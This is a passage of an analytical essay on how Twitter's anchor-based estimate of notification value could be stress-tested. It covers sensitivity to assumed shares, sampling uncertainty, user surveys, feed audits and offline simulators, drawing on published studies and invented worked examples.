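In the full graph, lingering on a tweet for more than 20 seconds has a value of 0.991, higher than a like or a retweet. Milli and colleagues call the relative strength of the behaviours reasonable, noting that likes and retweets rank above video watches and link clicks, but they don't discuss the high value for lingering. If the designers think lingering is better evidence of value than a retweet, they should explain why.

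Users who lingered for over 20 seconds pressed "See less often" about three times as often as users who retweeted, which doesn't support lingering's high position either. In the second graph, lingering had a value of only 0.296, below clicks and link clicks.

Presses count much less against lingers of over 20 seconds than against the other six behaviours. A rough measure of how heavily each press counts is the behaviour's unvalued share in the full graph divided by its relative press rate. This ratio is between 0.05 and 0.08 for likes, retweets, replies, link clicks, video watches and lingers of over six seconds, but below 0.005 for lingers of over 20 seconds. If presses counted as heavily against these long lingers as against the other six behaviours, the value of a long linger would be between about 0.85 and 0.90, lower than that of a reply.

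The difference may be justified, for example if long lingers are concentrated in statuses where presses are common. It could also come from how the graph links the three overlapping thresholds. A team would need to find the cause before ranking by this score, because the objective would otherwise reward viewing time very strongly.

### If users valued some of the random notifications

Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter sent at random. Pearl warns that if the assumed error rates of a noisy measurement are wrong, the corrected estimate stays biased no matter how large the sample is. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) describes how epidemiologists usually handle this problem. They take values, or a range of values, for such quantities from outside the data and recalculate the result. Milli and colleagues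 report results for only one set of assumed shares.

The invented example from the derivation shows what the exercise would look like. It had a million notifications, with users clicking on 10% of all notifications and 4% of random ones. Let r be the share of random notifications that users valued, and keep the share for algorithmic ones at half. The estimated click rate for unvalued notifications is then

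P(click | V=0) = (0.04 − 2r × 0.10) / (1 − 2r)

With r = 0 this gives the original 4%. With r = 10% it gives 2.5%, or 12,500 unvalued clicks instead of 20,000. The 400 presses are then 3.2% of those clicks, and each press represents about 31 unvalued notifications instead of 50.

| Random notifications that users valued | Click | Like | Reply | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
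| 5% | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 20% | no solution | no solution | no solution | no solution |

The model fails at 20% because its estimated click rate for unvalued notifications reaches zero. A rate of zero would mean that nobody clicks a notification they don't value, but the logs contain 400 presses on clicked notifications.

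The row for 15% is more worrying because all its values are possible. The value for opting out is above 0.5, which would make turning off notifications a sign that the user liked this notification. A team that checked only for negative values would have noticed a problem at 0% and missed the worse one at 15%.

The values of likes and replies barely change, which is reassuring if the platform only wants to send more of what people like. Twitter's published figures also leave a wider margin than the example does. If users clicked on the logged notifications about as often as on the algorithmic sample, a share of 10% would move the value of a click from 0.652 to about 0.69, and the model would not break until the share was a little over 30%. The assumed half for algorithmic notifications doesn't affect the values while r is 0, because the unvalued click rate then comes only from the random sample.

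### Comparing behaviours from different statuses

In every row of that table that has a solution, likes rank above replies and replies above opt-outs, because press rates alone determine the order of behaviours that follow a click.

Behaviours from different statuses have no such protection. Suppose that users also opened 80,000 of the million notifications from the home screen and later saw them in the tab, and that they opened 8% of algorithmic notifications but 2% of random ones. With r = 0, there are 10,000 unvalued opens. If those drew 100 presses, the chance of a press on an unvalued open is 1%. Suppose also that 2,000 link clicks followed an open and drew 3 presses. At the same 1% rate, 3 presses represent 300 unvalued link clicks, so the value of a link click is 1 − 300/2,000 = 0.85. Replies after a click in the tab have a value of 0.90, so they rank above link clicks.

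With r = 10%, the estimated open rate for unvalued notifications falls from 2% to 0.5%. The estimates become 2,500 unvalued opens, a 4% chance of a press and 75 unvalued link clicks. The value of a link click rises to 0.96 and the value of a reply to 0.94, so a link click is now worth more than a reply, even though user behavior hasn't changed.

Many comparisons in the published table mix statuses, because a like or a reply can follow either a click or an open. The team could have shown which parts of the order are reliable by reporting the values separately for each status, at several values of r.

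### How many presses lie behind a number

The reply value of 0.90 in the invented example is estimated from four presses. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so an observed count of 4 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average from 1.1 to 10.2. Since each press represents 50 unvalued notifications, the value of a reply could be anything from 0.74 to 0.97. For likes, with 10 presses, the range is 0.91 to 0.98. The example's data can't establish that likes are worth more than replies. For opt-outs, the range is −1.10 to 0.38, so their negative value could easily be due to chance.

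With a hundred times as many notifications and the same rates, replies would lie between 0.89 and 0.91, and likes would be within 0.005 of 0.95. Twitter may well have had that much data for its common behaviours, but the paper gives no counts or intervals. Distinguishing its 0.949 for likes from its 0.956 for retweets would take very roughly 350 presses on notifications of each kind. At the highest press rate consistent with the published figures, that means at least 110,000 retweeted notifications in three days.

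Quotes show the problem most clearly. Their value is exactly 1 under every graph, which means that the logs contained no presses on a quoted notification, or too few to change the rounded value. An observed count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to 3.7. In the invented example, if users had quoted 1,000 tweets, the value of a quote could be as low as 0.82.

Analysts often measure this kind of uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of users at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and fit the model to that set. They do this perhaps a thousand times to see how much the results vary. Drawing whole users is better than drawing single notifications, because one person may press the button on everything they receive. A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty for quotes, because the logs contain no presses on quotes and neither would any sample drawn from them. The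 value would be 1 every time, and the interval would have no width.

### Other days and other users

Milli and colleagues say that a platform can regularly fit the model to new data, as long as the anchor and the graph stay stable. Refitting is useful, they point out, because watching a video presumably revealed less about the viewer once Twitter began to play videos automatically. Fitting the same graph to several other three-day periods would show how stable the values are when the product hasn't changed. They could still vary, since people may treat a notification differently at work and on a Sunday, and a big news story or a football final could dominate any three days.

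Two fits will never agree exactly, so the question is whether they differ by more than sampling noise. Suppose that 200,000 replies draw 400 presses in one period and 480 in the next. If everything else stays the same, the value of a reply drops from 0.90 to 0.88. That is a small change, but almost three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the values move like this from week to week, a ranking system shouldn't make fine distinctions between them. (Once the platform ranks by the score, the score itself will also change what users do.)

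A short window can also cut off late responses. If someone receives a notification on the third evening and presses "See less often" the next morning, the press may not appear in the logs, and the model will overrate whatever else that user did. Leaving out the last day's notifications but keeping that day's presses would show whether this matters.

The single press rate for each status also hides differences between people. Suppose two equally large groups of users each made half of the example's 20,000 unvalued clicks. The first group presses the button on 3% of its clicks and the second on 1%, for the overall rate of 2%. If all 2,000 replies came from the first group, the four presses would imply a value of 0.93. If they all came from the second, the value would be 0.80, but the pooled model gives 0.90 in both cases.

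Designers of tests and surveys face this problem too when they compare groups using questions, also called anchors, that they assume work the same way for everyone. The comparison is valid only if that assumption is true (*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, 2021). Checking it can take a lot of work. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four reference questions from each of two American surveys from 2008, tests whether the measurement works alike across groups, and adds bootstrap and simulation checks. A platform could at least fit the model separately by country, account age and number of notifications received. The logs would still omit the most annoyed users, who turned off their notifications before the three days began.

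### A second anchor

Everything so far relies on one button. In *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis*, Halpern and colleagues explain that an analyst can estimate the error rates of two anchors for the same latent variable from the data, given any third observation that correlates with them. For Twitter, estimating the error rates this way could replace the assumption that nobody valued a random notification.

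The two anchors must be independent once value is known. Opting out would be the natural partner for "See less often", but opt-outs coincide with presses at about 201 times the average rate, so something besides value, such as a user's temper, clearly links the two. Muting or blocking the author might have the same problem. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) allows for one source of error shared by all the measurements, but still needs at least two anchors. It must also assume that there is only one such source, which the paper calls "the load-bearing and untestable assumption". Halpern and colleagues say their own anchors are never perfect in practice.

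A second anchor can be useful even without any of this. The team could refit the model with muting in place of "See less often" and check whether retweets, likes and replies stay in the same order. If they don't, the original order reflects something about the "See less often" button.

### Predicting the presses

The main threat to the model is still the furious replier, who answers a tweet they hate and never presses the button. This can be partly tested, because the graph predicts how many presses each combination of behaviours should get. If the counts in the invented example are multiplied by a hundred, about 21,900 notifications get both a like and a reply, and the model counts 500 of them as unvalued. At a press rate of 2%, those 500 should get about 10 presses. If the logs contained 30, the independence assumption would have failed for that pair, and its value would be nearer 0.93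 than 0.98. The team could repeat this check for every pair of behaviours with enough data. The published table can't be used for it, because the table covers only single behaviours, for which the method matches the presses by design.

Researchers who work with medical records have developed similar checks. Halpern and colleagues set aside 1,000 patients from their hospital data, hid one anchor for each and chose the version of the model that best guessed which was missing, so they needed no true diagnoses for this step. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *A maximum likelihood approach to electronic health record phenotyping*, built a model from patients whom an anchor identifies as having a disease and others whose status is unknown. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Testing calibration of phenotyping models using positive-only electronic health record data*, studied whether such a model's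 probabilities are accurate when nobody has labelled the healthy patients. Checks are needed because a broken independence assumption can severely bias the estimates, as *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping with Internally Assessable Performance (PhIAP)* (2019) reports from simulations and hospital data.

*Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* includes a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. On Twitter, an analyst could shuffle the likes, replies and opt-outs at random among the clicked notifications and refit the model. Their estimated values should then all be near 0.80, the value of a click in the example. The scatter around 0.80 would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

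*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* gives a formal test of whether labels fall at random within a class. The analyst ranks unlabelled cases by how closely they resemble labelled ones and takes enough from the top to fill the class. The analyst then assigns artificial labels at random within the class, many times, and compares their spread with that of the real labels. On clicked notifications, the test might show that users press the button far more readily for some unvalued notifications than for others. But the analyst has to know the size of the class, which on Twitter again depends on the random notifications. The ranking is also trained on the presses. If furious repliers never press the button, their notifications will look nothing like the labelled ones, the ranking will leave them out of the class, and the model could pass the test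 while getting these users wrong.

Outsiders can't run any of these checks on Twitter's logs, but they could try the method on public data. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that replaced some recommended videos with random ones for about two weeks. The data contain about 1.2 million random showings to 27,285 users, alongside hundreds of millions of ordinary recommendations, and record 12 kinds of feedback, including "hate", a plausible anchor. These data are enough to fit the three graphs, vary the assumed shares and compare the first week with the second. The dataset includes only users who received at least 10 random videos, so people who rarely open the app are mostly missing, and an estimate for them would need other data.

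## Comparing the estimated value with what users say

A platform may never be able to tell from its logs which users replied in anger, but it could ask users what they thought of a notification. Milli and colleagues suggest checking the estimated value against surveys, though they don't report doing it.

### Asking about single notifications

The platform picks notifications at random, asks each recipient something like "Was this worth sending you?", and compares the answer with the model's estimate for that notification.

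The survey sample has to include notifications that people ignored. In the earlier invented example, the model estimated that users valued nearly half of the notifications they didn't click. Twitter couldn't check that estimate by surveying only people who had clicked. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from Meta, describes surveys that appear after randomly chosen videos, whether the user watched, liked or skipped them.

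But a purely random sample contains few rare behaviours. In that example, 10,000 answers would cover about 1,000 clicks, 100 likes, 20 replies and 5 opt-outs. It would be better to ask about, say, 400 notifications for each behaviour and weight the answers by how often each behaviour occurs. The question should also come late, because someone who has just said in a survey that a notification was useless may not bother to press "See less often".

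What a survey measures depends on how its questions are worded. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions on a video feed in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether the video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. The researchers averaged each user's answers within each type of content and found that answers about coming back had a correlation of 0.63 with those about time and 0.58 with those about interests. Answers about coming back were more closely correlated with those about time for learning and do-it-yourself videos (0.69, against 0.55 for interests), and with those about interests for celebrity and fashion videos (0.65, against 0.51 for time).

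An estimate of value could pass with one question and fail with another, so designers should choose the question that best expresses what they mean by value before they see any answers. They should also check that people understand it. Bakhshi and colleagues had eight people think aloud while answering, and seven could reliably tell the new question from the other two.

The next step is calibration, which means checking whether the estimated probabilities match the share of users who say yes. Twitter's team assumed that half of all notifications were valued, so the raw estimates needn't match. Suppose that users in the earlier example say no to 75% of notifications. For single behaviours, the formula then multiplies every "not valued" share by 1.5, and this one correction should bring all of them into line:

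| What the user did | "Not valued", original estimate | After correction | Users who say no (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No click | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Click | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Like | 5% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Reply | 10% | 15% | 40% |

Here the model works except for replies, where users replying in anger would produce this kind of gap. The sample has 400 replies, so the margin of error on that 40% is about five percentage points, and chance could not explain the gap.

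For users who did several things at once, the team can group notifications into bands by estimated value and compare how often users say yes in each band. If they say yes more often in the 0.9 band than in the 0.8 band, the bands are in the right order, which is enough for ranking even if the values themselves are inaccurate.

To see whether the estimate predicts users' answers better than clicks do, the team could pair notifications that got a yes with ones that got a no and count how often each score ranks the yes higher, with ties counting as half. In the example, clicks alone would get 62%. A score that also sorted the clicked notifications perfectly would reach only about 65%, because 90% of notifications got no click and the model has no information to tell them apart. The team should therefore repeat the comparison among clicked notifications only, where clicks alone get 50% because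 every pair ties.

A weighted sum of all the logged behaviours would be a stronger baseline than clicks. Its weights should be fitted to half of the survey answers and tested on the other half, with each user's answers kept in the same half so that the test doesn't reward overfitting to individual users. If the sum predicts the held-out answers better than the anchor model does, the platform would do better to learn from surveys directly. The team should also test the prediction available before a notification is sent, since the platform would use it to choose which notifications to send.

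The estimate can match users' answers on average and still be wrong for some groups. Among notifications with the same score, new and long-time users should say yes about equally often, and so should users in different countries. Surveys can't show whether the score is biased by an author's sex or race, because if users are prejudiced against some authors, a score that reproduces the prejudice will agree with their answers.

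### Who answers, and what they say

Most people ignore most surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If half of all notifications disappoint users, and satisfied users answer 10% of surveys while disappointed users answer 5%, two thirds of the answers will be favourable.

Bakhshi and colleagues correct for non-response by estimating each user's chance of answering from traits such as age, region, time on the platform and activity. They then give more weight to responses from users who were unlikely to answer. After weighting, respondents and non-respondents differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every trait used. The correction accounts only for these traits, so bias remains if satisfied and disappointed users who match on them answer at different rates. Like the logs, a survey misses people who have already turned notifications off.

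Respondents may give answers that flatter them, for example by claiming to want more science and less gossip. Random error mostly obscures differences between behaviours. Flattering answers are worse for validation because they can create false differences, for instance by making gossip look less valued than it is.

Timing matters too. Asking immediately avoids faulty memory, but it captures the reaction of the moment, and a person may think differently the next day. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, put this into a formula. Each item has an enrichment u (what it is really worth to the user) and a temptation v (its immediate pull). Users choose the item with the highest

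λ_C · u + (1 − λ_C) · v

and rate items by the same formula with a different weight, λ_F. The model assumes that λ_F is larger than λ_C, so ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do.

Suppose an essay has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, while a gossip clip has 2 and 9. With λ_C = 0.3, the essay scores 3.8 and the clip 6.9, so the user picks the clip. With λ_F = 0.6, the essay is rated higher, 5.6 to 4.8. But with λ_F = 0.5, the clip is rated higher, 5.5 to 5.0, even though the user is still more thoughtful when rating than when choosing. So ratings can be better evidence than clicks and still put items in the wrong order.

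Anwar and colleagues base the assumption about λ_F on the idea that rating involves more reflection than choosing, but they don't measure whether it does. A one-tap survey in the middle of a feed may not involve much reflection. A platform could test this by surveying some users immediately and others the next day.

### An audit of Twitter's main feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to this kind of validation, although it tested Twitter's engagement ranking and not the value estimate. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

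Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

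The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological timeline:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
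| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed does. In the audit, users judged the algorithm's feed barely better than the chronological one overall, and worse for political tweets.

On average, users still responded favourably to the political tweets the algorithm chose, though slightly less so than to the chronological ones. An earlier version of the paper, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) under the same title, gives the average answers, with yes counting as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. The algorithm's political tweets averaged 0.465 and the chronological ones 0.519, which means that yeses outnumbered noes by about 47 and 52 percentage points respectively.

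The participants weren't typical of Twitter users. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. People could take part up to four times. Of the 2,504 sessions that began with consent, 1,730 ended with usable answers, and the rest failed at the extension, the questionnaire or the attention checks. Participants also rated about twenty tweets in a row, which differs from scrolling past them.

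The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, or what users say they want when asked. For each person, they kept the ten tweets that person had rated highest. This feed had less anger, sadness and partisanship, and more happiness, than the algorithm's feed.

Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Compared with the algorithm's feed, the simulated feed did not improve how readers felt about either side. A value estimate that matched users' answers perfectly could therefore favour posts they already agree with, and designers have to decide whether such agreement is part of what they mean by value.

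This part of the audit was exploratory, and the pool of tweets was small. At least half of all answers were yes, so a typical person liked nine or more of about 18 distinct tweets. The simulation therefore mostly dropped unwanted tweets and did little to pick out favourites. Twitter could draw on a much larger pool, perhaps with more civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed contained much less of this hostility, and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side.

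The effect of ranking by stated preference also seems to depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement.

### What people mean by a button

"See less often" is literally about frequency. A user might enjoy a notification about a friend's tweet and still press the button to get fewer such notifications, which contradicts an assumption of the Twitter model. Others might press it because they dislike the author, have already seen the tweet or tapped it by mistake.

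A short survey of people who have just pressed the button would show how common each reason is. If one press in five came from someone who had valued the notification, the values in the earlier example would change from 0.95 to 1.00 for a like, from 0.90 to 0.93 for a reply, and from −0.20 to −0.53 for an opt-out. Their order would stay the same. But if the share were any larger, the value of a like would go above 1, a sign that something else in the model was wrong.

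Surveying people who didn't press would test the other half of the assumption, that unhappy users in the same situation are equally likely to press, but it takes many more answers. If 2% of people who clicked on a notification and didn't value it press the button, the platform needs about 5,000 such people to find 100 presses, and thousands more to see whether those who replied are different.

Platforms give these buttons different names and purposes. Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes the "Not Interested" button on Reels, Facebook's short videos, as a way to tell the system that a recommendation was wrong. That purpose is better suited to an anchor than a request to see something less often, but users may press the button for reasons other than the one the platform intended.

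Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often struggled to get recommendations that matched their stated preferences, even when controls were available. If experienced users learn that a button has little effect, they may stop pressing it while new users continue. The model would then overrate whatever experienced users do most, because their complaints would be missing.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users tried to push unwanted posts out of their feeds by liking other things. Such likes reflect users' dislike of the unwanted posts more than their interest in the liked ones. People also use likes as bookmarks or to end a conversation.

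Replies look even less reliable. In their study of X, Epstein and colleagues also compared people's stated values with the values in the posts they engaged with. The correlation for likes was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and for reposts it was 0.41 and 0.28. For replies it was −0.07 and 0.06, so replies had little or no relationship to people's stated values. Yet the Twitter model rated replies almost as highly as likes.

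This comparison is only suggestive, since notifications are a different product and a clash of values doesn't necessarily make a post unwelcome. The sample was also small, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 of those events. Still, a platform with a limited survey budget should ask users about replies first.

### Recognising a feed and preferring it

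Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried to give users more expressive controls than a single button. Their system ranks a person's X feed by values such as caring, tradition or achievement. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each of 19 values. The system then multiplies each score by a weight between −1 and 1, which the user can set with a slider, and adds up the results.

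In the first experiment, run in March 2025, 141 people each compared two versions of their own feed four times. Each version showed 20 posts from the same pool of about 270. One kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that was important to the participant according to a questionnaire. The researchers named and defined the value, then asked the participant which feed contained more of it.

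Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, when guessing would have given 50%. About 37% of them got all four right, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied by value, from 100% for preserving nature to 47% for not upsetting other people. In a second experiment with 250 people, who set the sliders themselves, recognition weakened as they combined more values and then levelled off.

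This is good evidence that the scores capture something people can see, and that the ranking changes the feed noticeably. But participants judged which feed contained more of a given value, not which they would rather read. Someone could correctly identify the feed with more posts about tradition and still find it dull. The questionnaire measured what people value in life, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what people want in a feed.

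The same test would be less informative for Twitter's estimate. People can look for "caring" because it has a definition, but the value that Twitter's model estimates doesn't correspond to any visible quality they could look for. A platform would have to show users two unlabelled sets of notifications, one ranked by the estimate and one by predicted clicks, and ask which they would rather receive.

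### Training a ranking model on survey answers

A platform can train its ranking on surveys instead of using them to check an estimate. In their audit, Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms have built models to predict survey answers and use them in ranking.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts users' survey answers. Each day, Facebook asks a random sample of people watching videos how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collects thousands of answers. Meta reduces the answers to match or no match and trains the model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what the user will do. Those predictions draw on far more data than the survey, so a few thousand answers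 can be enough to learn how to weigh them.

Meta compares the model with the rule it used before to guess people's interests:

| Agreement with survey answers | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classed correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of users' matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

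Users called about 39% of the videos a match. Meta doesn't report this share, but it follows from the three figures in either column. A rule that called every video a mismatch would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The new model is clearly better than both. Out of 1,000 videos, it would predict about 411 matches, of which users would confirm 260, and it would miss another 133.

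A model trained to predict users' answers, by a company with enormous amounts of data, still gets more than a quarter of them wrong. Some of those errors must come from the answers themselves, because people are inconsistent and a five-point scale has to be split in two at some cutoff. This error rate is a useful benchmark for Twitter's estimate, although Twitter's estimate is easier to make because it can use what people did after seeing the item.

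Meta's baseline was an unspecified "heuristic rule", so the figures don't show how much better the model is than clicks or watch time alone. They also only measure agreement with users' answers to the question the model was trained to predict, whether something "matches your interests", which may differ from their answers about whether it was "worth your time".

The survey model's score is one input, alongside engagement, to a larger ranking formula. It gives likely matches a modest boost and demotes likely mismatches. Meta says the change improved both survey ratings and engagement in a live test with over 10 million users.

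Bakhshi and colleagues went further and chose their survey question for its link to behaviour. The question, about coming back for similar posts, was a better predictor of next-day return than the other two questions or engagement signals. That makes it valuable to a business that depends on return visits, but people also return to things they regret, so predicting a visit isn't the same as measuring value. If a platform keeps whichever question best predicts use of the app, its surveys will gradually become another measure of engagement.

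### Whether answers are any truer than clicks

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, because answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A user can say they would like to watch a documentary without spending the time to watch one. If surveys are less reliable than behaviour logs, researchers can't use them to correct the logs.

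A survey can still be useful for validation without being more accurate than behaviour, provided its errors have different causes. Impulse and curiosity distort clicks, while vanity and selective response distort survey answers. When an estimate built from behaviour agrees with those answers, any one of these biases is unlikely to explain the agreement. If the two disagree about replies, for example, the team knows to investigate that behaviour.

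The audit also gives some reason to think that users' answers contain real information. If the answers were pure noise, the political tweets in the two feeds would have received about the same ratings. A wish to look good could also explain why participants rated the algorithm's choices lower, since disapproving of angry politics sounds respectable. But people who only wanted to look good should also have rejected hostility towards their opponents, and the feed built from their answers kept about as much of it as the algorithm's feed did. That counts against this motive as the whole explanation, though some participants may consider such hostility respectable.

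Even sincere answers can be a poor guide to what to show. Anwar and colleagues mention that one of them ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. They argue that people get nothing from a worthwhile recommendation they never take up, so a system has to consider appeal as well as worth. They apply this mainly to sites like YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, but people also choose whether to open a notification.

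A platform could also test whether people answer a survey differently when their answers have consequences. It could tell a random half of respondents that their answers will decide which notifications they get for the next month, and tell the other half nothing. If both halves answer alike, self-flattery is probably a small problem. If the half who were told asks for more gossip and less science, the difference shows roughly how much the other half's answers were distorted.

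## Predicting live behaviour from logged data

Surveys and logs can show how users responded to notifications they have already received, but a ranking system has to choose notifications before users respond. To rank by estimated value, a platform must therefore predict the estimate for each candidate notification. Before launch, it will also want to predict how users would respond to the new policy as a whole. Both predictions have to come from data collected under the old ranking.

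### Predicting a score that depends on later behaviour

Milli and colleagues intend their estimate as a target for a later system to optimise, and they don't describe that system. A platform could build it in two ways. It could calculate the estimate for millions of past notifications and train a model to predict that number from what it knew before sending, such as the author, the topic and the user's history. Or it could keep its existing predictions of behaviour and average over everything the user might do:

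predicted value = Σ_b P(user does b | user, item) × P(V=1 | user does b)

Here b is a whole combination of behaviours, such as "clicked and liked but didn't reply", so separate predictions for likes and replies aren't quite enough. The formula also assumes that a combination means the same thing for every item, so a reply to a friend's holiday photo counts the same as a reply to a political insult.

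In the earlier invented example, the model estimated that users valued 80% of the notifications they clicked and about 47% of those they didn't. If clicks were the only behaviour on record, a notification with a 10% chance of a click would have a predicted value of 0.50, and one with a 30% chance would have 0.57. A higher chance of a click would always mean a higher predicted value, so ranking by value would give the same order as ranking by the chance of a click. The learned objective can change the order only through other behaviours, and some, such as replies and opt-outs, are much rarer than clicks and harder to predict.

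Good accuracy on past data can also be misleading. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Baseline and Incremental* that, on Instagram's main feed, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked posts before. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. A model could do well in an offline test by separating people who like many posts from people who like few, but still be little help in choosing between two posts for the same person. A platform should measure accuracy within each person's candidate posts as well as across all viewers.

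### Why the top predictions disappoint

Suppose a platform has 100 candidate notifications for one user. The true chance that the user will value a given notification averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The model's predictions are right on average, but each has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 0.68, but the true chance for that notification will be only about 0.59.

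Half of the notification's apparent advantage was error. The top notification usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model has overestimated it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The platform was still right to send that notification, since 0.59 is better than the average of 0.50, but it was wrong to expect 0.68.

If the errors are this simple, the platform can fix the forecast by moving every prediction halfway back towards the average. In practice, the right correction depends on how large the errors are among the items the new ranking will pick, but the logs mostly contain items the old ranking picked. Predictions are usually least reliable for unfamiliar authors and unusual topics. Large errors are more likely to produce extreme predictions, so these items can be overrepresented at the top of the list.

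The same thing happens when a team compares whole policies. If it tries 200 sets of weights on the same log, the forecast for the top-scoring set will probably be too high. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) address this by choosing the policy with the highest lower bound, which is the forecast minus a margin for uncertainty. They would choose a policy with a forecast of 0.15 ± 0.01 over one with 0.16 ± 0.04, because its lower bound is higher (0.14 compared with 0.12).

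Chen and colleagues point out that even the effects companies measure in live tests at launch are biased upwards, because companies launch the versions that looked best.

### Replaying sessions

One way to forecast a launch is to replay past or current sessions through the new ranking. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe the simulator that Facebook built for its News Feed. It worked in three steps:

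1. Send the items from a real session to the ranking system, with the new weights in place of the old ones.
2. For each item the system selects, use the existing models to predict what the user would do, such as the chance of a comment.
3. Add up the predictions over many sessions to estimate totals, such as the number of comments.

This method takes little extra work because the platform already has the prediction models, and it can handle any change to the weights. It can also make forecasts for items that the old ranking would never have shown, but there is no guarantee that they are accurate.

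One weakness is that the same models help choose the items and then estimate how well they will do. In the example with 100 candidates, a replay would forecast a value of 0.68 for the top notification because it has no information about the error in that estimate. The models have also learned from what the old ranking showed, so they become less reliable as the new ranking differs more from it.

A replay also tends to ignore the limits on people's time. If a new ranking fills a feed with posts that are each twice as likely to get a comment, the replay will forecast twice as many comments. But someone with five minutes may write one comment and close the app under either ranking. The mix of posts also affects how many a person gets through, since a long video can take as much time as a dozen photos.

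The timing of the replay also matters. Facebook's engineers ran the same 100 policies through the simulator in two one-hour periods, several days apart, and got noticeably different results because different people were online and there were different posts to rank. Letham and Bakshy found that the differences were usually simple shifts, so they repeated some of the policies in every run to estimate the size of the shift.

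### How well Facebook's simulator predicted live results

Letham and Bakshy compared the simulator with live tests in 11 tuning experiments, each of which varied 10 to 20 of the settings that determined a post's score. Each experiment began with 20 policies that Facebook tested on live users and 100 others that it ran only in the simulator. Each had nine outcomes, for a total of 99.

Letham and Bakshy also tested batches of 20 policies both in the simulator and live, to see the simulator's errors directly. The simulated results were generally correlated with the live ones, so the simulator could help tell better settings from worse ones. But it tended to overstate the size of the effects, and the gap grew as results moved further from those of the current settings. They think this is probably because people's limited time and attention are hard to model. The bias also differed between experiments,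 so Facebook couldn't use the same correction each time.

Letham and Bakshy combined live and simulated data in one statistical model, a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and it estimates a smooth surface that shows how an outcome changes with the settings. They fitted a live surface and a simulated surface together and estimated from the data how closely the two were related. They could then estimate where the simulated results were exaggerated, as long as the exaggeration changed smoothly from one setting to the next.

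In leave-one-out tests, the joint model predicted each live policy's result from the other 19 live policies and the 100 simulated ones. Its predictions were useful for most outcomes, whereas a model using only the live data did little better than guessing the average for most outcomes. Where the joint model's errors were high, it still did at least as well as the live-only model.

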